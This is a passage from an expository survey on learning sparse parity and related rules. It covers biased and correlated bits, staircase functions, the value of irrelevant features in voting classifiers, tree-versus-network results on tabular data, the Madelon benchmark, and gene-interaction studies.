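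The clue that a single relevant bit gives about the label weakens as the number of relevant bits, k, grows. If each bit has an average value of b, the label is +1 with probability ½(1 + b^(k−1)) when that bit is +1, and ½(1 − b^(k−1)) when it is −1. The table compares these two probabilities.

| Relevant bits | Each bit +1 with probability 0.75 | Each bit +1 with probability 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% and 25% | 55% and 45% |
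| 3 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 50.5% and 49.5% |
| 5 | 53.1% and 46.9% | 50.005% and 49.995% |

With the stronger bias, each extra relevant bit halves the difference, which roughly quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it. With the weaker bias, when there are five relevant bits, each is almost as well hidden as in pure parity, and detecting one would take on the order of 100 million examples.

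*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) uses a mixture of biased and fair strings to show a gap between gradient descent and kernel methods. Its model starts as a weighted sum of the bits. Training on the single-bit clues gives the relevant bits larger weights, and the model then outputs the parity of the bits whose weights exceed a threshold. It reaches zero error, while no kernel of reasonable size is guaranteed to do much better than always predicting 0. The parity operation is built into the model, so the result is about finding the relevant bits, not learning how to combine them.

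### Correlated bits

A relevant bit can also correlate with the label when it is equally likely to be +1 or −1. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) used an odd number of relevant bits and drew half the examples uniformly. In the other half, the relevant bits were all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the irrelevant bits stayed random. Multiplying an odd number of equal bits gives the same value as each bit, so every relevant bit in this half equals the label. Overall, a relevant bit matches the label 75% of the time, whatever the value of k, while an irrelevant bit matches it 50% of the time.

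They prove that a network with one hidden layer can learn the parity from such data by gradient descent.

1. The first gradient step gives large weights to the relevant bits and changes the others very little.
2. Some hidden neurons then respond to the sum of the relevant bits and almost nothing else.
3. Further training finds output weights that turn these neurons' responses into the parity.

A linear classifier on a fixed set of features can be right 75% of the time by copying one relevant bit. But for at least one choice of relevant bits, it can barely beat chance on the uniform half unless the number of features or the size of its weights grows exponentially with k. The hints therefore reveal which bits matter without making the rule linear.

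The theorem requires k to be at most about the tenth root of n, which is far from practical sizes. Ignoring constants, a parity of seven bits would need strings of about 280 million bits.

Daniely and Malach trained classifiers to tell whether the sum of a strip of handwritten digits was even or odd. With one digit, a network and several linear methods did about equally well. With three, the network reached almost 80% accuracy and the linear methods barely beat chance. Odd and even digits are about equally common, so any one of the three digits reveals little about the answer by itself, but all three are relevant. The experiment therefore tests whether a classifier can handle an interaction between digits, not whether it can ignore irrelevant ones.

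### Rules that reveal their bits in turn

Even with fair, independent bits, most rules reveal more than parity does. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀,

in which each term adds one bit to the previous term. The output is a number instead of a class. Bit 1 is correlated with the output by itself, so a learner can find it first. Multiplying the output by x₁ then cancels x₁ from every term and leaves 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃ + …, where bit 2 stands out. The learner can repeat this for each remaining bit.

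A staircase function is a sum of parities, each with one more bit than the last, so a learner can find its bits one at a time. For a ten-bit staircase with 30 input bits, this takes at most 255 checks of single bits. Finding a ten-bit parity on its own would mean searching about 30 million sets of bits. Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on both functions with the same settings. It learned the staircase almost perfectly and learned nothing about the parity, although the staircase contains that parity as its last term. Measurements during training showed that the network learned the staircase's terms from shortest to longest.

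They also prove that a network can learn any such function in polynomial time if the number of terms is polynomial and their coefficients are neither very large nor very small. However, the proof uses an unusual network trained one layer at a time, while the experiment used an ordinary network.

A staircase can add several new bits in one step. Leap complexity, introduced earlier, is the largest number of new bits that a learner must find at once. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjecture that a function of leap complexity L takes about n^(L−1) training steps, or about n if L is 1. They prove a version of this for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, under technical conditions on the training. In a test with 100 bits, a network learned a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the one before. The error stayed flat before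 each new product was learned and then dropped. The largest product uses one of about 4 × 10¹⁶ possible sets of 14 bits, but the network never had to find more than five new bits at a time.

Kernel methods cannot use these steps, so the number of examples they need depends on the longest product, whether or not shorter ones lead up to it. A comparison on pure parity therefore understates networks' advantage over them on rules with a staircase structure.

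If all rules count equally, few leave every bit uncorrelated with the label. With fair bits, 18 of the 256 possible rules on three bits do so (7%), as do 648 of the 65,536 on four bits (1%) and less than 0.1% of those on five bits. Real rules are not drawn at random from all possible rules, so these percentages don't measure how often such rules occur in practice. But a rule must be exactly balanced for none of its relevant bits to correlate with the label individually, and small departures from that balance create correlations.

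### When it pays to keep irrelevant features

The third assumption was that a good classifier ignores irrelevant features. Helmbold and Long (2012) show in *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* that a classifier can do better by including many of them. They consider data in which many features each predict the class slightly better than chance and are independent of one another within each class. The classifier takes a majority vote of the features it includes.

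Suppose n features vote and k of them are relevant, each matching the class with probability ½ + γ. The probability that the vote is wrong is then at most

exp(−2γ²k²/n).

The correct side's lead grows in proportion to k, the number of relevant features, while the random votes mostly cancel and leave noise that grows only as √n. If a classifier doubles the number of relevant features by using four times as many features in total, the bound stays the same, and if it can do so with a smaller increase in the total, the bound falls.

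In their example, 1,000 features each match the class or its opposite 60% of the time, and another 99,000 are random. There are 100 training examples. The classifier includes a feature, reversed if necessary, when it matches enough of the training labels. The next table gives the expected numbers of included features at several thresholds and the resulting accuracy under a normal approximation.

| Matches required out of 100 | Relevant features used | Irrelevant features used | Accuracy |
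|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 990 | 91,000 | 74% |
| 60 | 543 | 5,600 | 92% |
| 64 | 239 | 660 | 95% |
| 70 | 25 | 8 | 81% |

The strictest threshold selects mostly relevant features, but too few of them. The best threshold in the table accepts almost three irrelevant features for every relevant one. Helmbold and Long found the same pattern when they ran the experiment. With so few examples, no method can confidently tell whether a particular feature is relevant, yet the vote is right more than 90% of the time.

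They also prove that the error of the inclusive vote approaches zero as γ shrinks and the number of features grows at a suitable rate. Under the same conditions, a more selective method, with an average of at least half its chosen features relevant, has an error of at least about 12.5%.

Parity violates both assumptions behind the error bound for voting. Each relevant bit matches the label exactly half the time, so its advantage over chance, γ, is 0 and the bound becomes 1, which guarantees nothing. The relevant bits are also not independent within a class. In the +1 class of a two-bit parity, for instance, they are always equal. Voting works by combining weak evidence from many features, but a single bit of a parity provides no evidence about the label.

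How selective a classifier should be therefore depends on the data. Gene-expression data may be closer to Helmbold and Long's model than to parity. Helmbold and Long reproduce a result in which the most accurate classifier used well over 1,000 genes after training on a few dozen examples, though nobody knows how many of those genes were relevant. A method that gives weight to many features could do well on such data and still fail on parity.

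### Natural data sets and tables

OBLIVION, Langley and Sage's backward-elimination method, lost its advantage over C4.5 on their six natural data sets. The results below also include nearest neighbour.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Voting records, mushrooms, DNA promoters, breast cancer | No difference between the three methods |
| Chess endgames | C4.5 learned fastest and nearest neighbour slowest |
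| Meanings of words | C4.5 and OBLIVION were equal, and both beat nearest neighbour |

Nearest neighbour is sensitive to irrelevant features, so its equal performance on the first four problems suggests that they contained few. C4.5 and OBLIVION used only a few features on those problems, and Langley and Sage guessed that the others were redundant. The chess and word-meaning problems probably did contain irrelevant features, but C4.5's results showed no sign of interactions that would mislead a greedy tree. These are inferences from learning curves on six small problems, since nobody could count the irrelevant features directly.

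In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tested the effect of uninformative columns more directly, by removing them. They assembled 45 data sets and found that ensembles of decision trees generally beat neural networks, even after extensive tuning. For the classification tasks with numerical columns, they then ranked the columns with a random forest and removed the least important ones. Removing up to half the columns barely affected a tree ensemble, and an ensemble trained only on the removed columns predicted poorly, so many columns were close to useless.

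Removing uninformative columns narrowed the gap between the tree ensembles and a ResNet (a feed-forward network with shortcut connections), and adding columns of random noise widened it. A transformer adapted to tables was less sensitive to these changes than the ResNet. The appendix to *TabPFN* reports a similar experiment in which a feed-forward network improved after the least informative 20% of columns were removed. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, TabPFN still worked when only two of 512 columns were informative.

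Trees do better than feed-forward networks on these tables, the reverse of their ranking on sparse parity, where greedy trees need exponentially many examples and networks do not. A practitioner who tested only on parity would have chosen the wrong method for these tables. Trees probably do better here because a useful column in a real table usually helps a tree even before it has found the other columns that column interacts with.

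Ranking the columns with a random forest could have hidden some parity-like interactions, because a forest would give low importance to columns that matter only in combination. But if networks had been relying on many such columns, removing them should have reduced the networks' performance more than the trees'. Grinsztajn and colleagues also excluded artificial data and tasks whose labels follow exactly from the inputs, such as poker hands, and parity-like rules may be more common in such data.

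Grinsztajn and colleagues attribute part of the networks' difficulty to rotation invariance. Training an ordinary feed-forward network gives the same result if someone first rotates the data, mixing all the columns together. An earlier theorem by Andrew Ng shows that, in the worst case, the number of examples such a method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. Trees are not rotation invariant, because they test one column at a time. When Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated the data at random, the ResNet's accuracy barely changed, while the trees' accuracy fell below that of the networks.

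Sparse parity also depends on individual columns, and Edelman and colleagues used this similarity to improve networks for tabular data. Their experiments on parity had favoured very wide networks in which each hidden neuron starts with only a few non-zero weights. They tried the same design on 16 of the classification tasks, with training sets cut to various fractions of full size. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, an earlier version of their paper, specifies 100 trials per setting, each with a new random training sample.

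Wider networks almost always did better. Sparse starting weights helped on some tasks, most clearly when the training set was very small, and the best networks sometimes beat tuned random forests. Edelman and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. Greater width helps networks on many kinds of data, so its benefit here is weak evidence for a link to parity. The benefit of sparse starting weights is more specific, because they tie each neuron to particular columns, so rotating the data now affects training. Parity was useful here as a source of design ideas, even though results on it ranked the existing methods wrongly.

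### Madelon and gene interactions

Madelon, an artificial benchmark, is closer to sparse parity than these tables are. Isabelle Guyon created it for a feature-selection competition in 2003. Its examples form 32 clusters at the corners of a five-dimensional cube, and each cluster has a random label. Each of the 2,000 training examples has 500 features, made up of the five coordinates, 15 linear combinations of them, and 480 distractors.

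Madelon's labels depend on a combination of features, as in XOR, but the rule is random instead of a parity. Fewer than one in a thousand random labellings of the 32 corners leave all five coordinates uncorrelated with the label. A coordinate reduced to high or low typically matches the label or its opposite about 57% of the time. With 2,000 examples, the best match by chance among the 480 distractors is only about 53%. A method can therefore make progress on Madelon by checking features separately, which would be impossible on parity. The 15 features that combine the five coordinates also give it several ways to recover the same information. A good score on Madelon shows that a method can handle many distractors and some interaction, but not that it can find features with no individual effect.

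The closest natural case is a disease that depends on a combination of gene variants, none of which changes the risk by itself. Suppose a disease affects 10% of people who carry exactly one copy of a variant at exactly one of two places in the genome, and nobody else. If both variants have a frequency of 50% and people mate at random, half the population carries exactly one copy at the first place, and half carries exactly one copy at the second. The disease is then a noisy label for the XOR of two fair bits, and the risk given what a person carries at either place alone is always 5%.

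The balance disappears at other frequencies. If both variants have a frequency of 30%, then at each place 42% of people carry exactly one copy. The risk is 5.8% for people with one copy at the first place and 4.2% for everyone else. A study of tens of thousands of people could detect this difference by testing each variant separately. The biological rule is the same, but each variant is now correlated with risk on its own, just as each relevant bit is correlated with parity when the bits are biased.

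When the frequencies do hide the variants' individual effects, a study of 500,000 variants has about 125 billion pairs and 2 × 10¹⁶ triples to test, which is one reason geneticists took up Relief and its successors. It is uncertain how often diseases depend on such interactions. Many variants are known to have effects of their own, but that is poor evidence that purely joint effects are rare, because studies that test one variant at a time would miss them.
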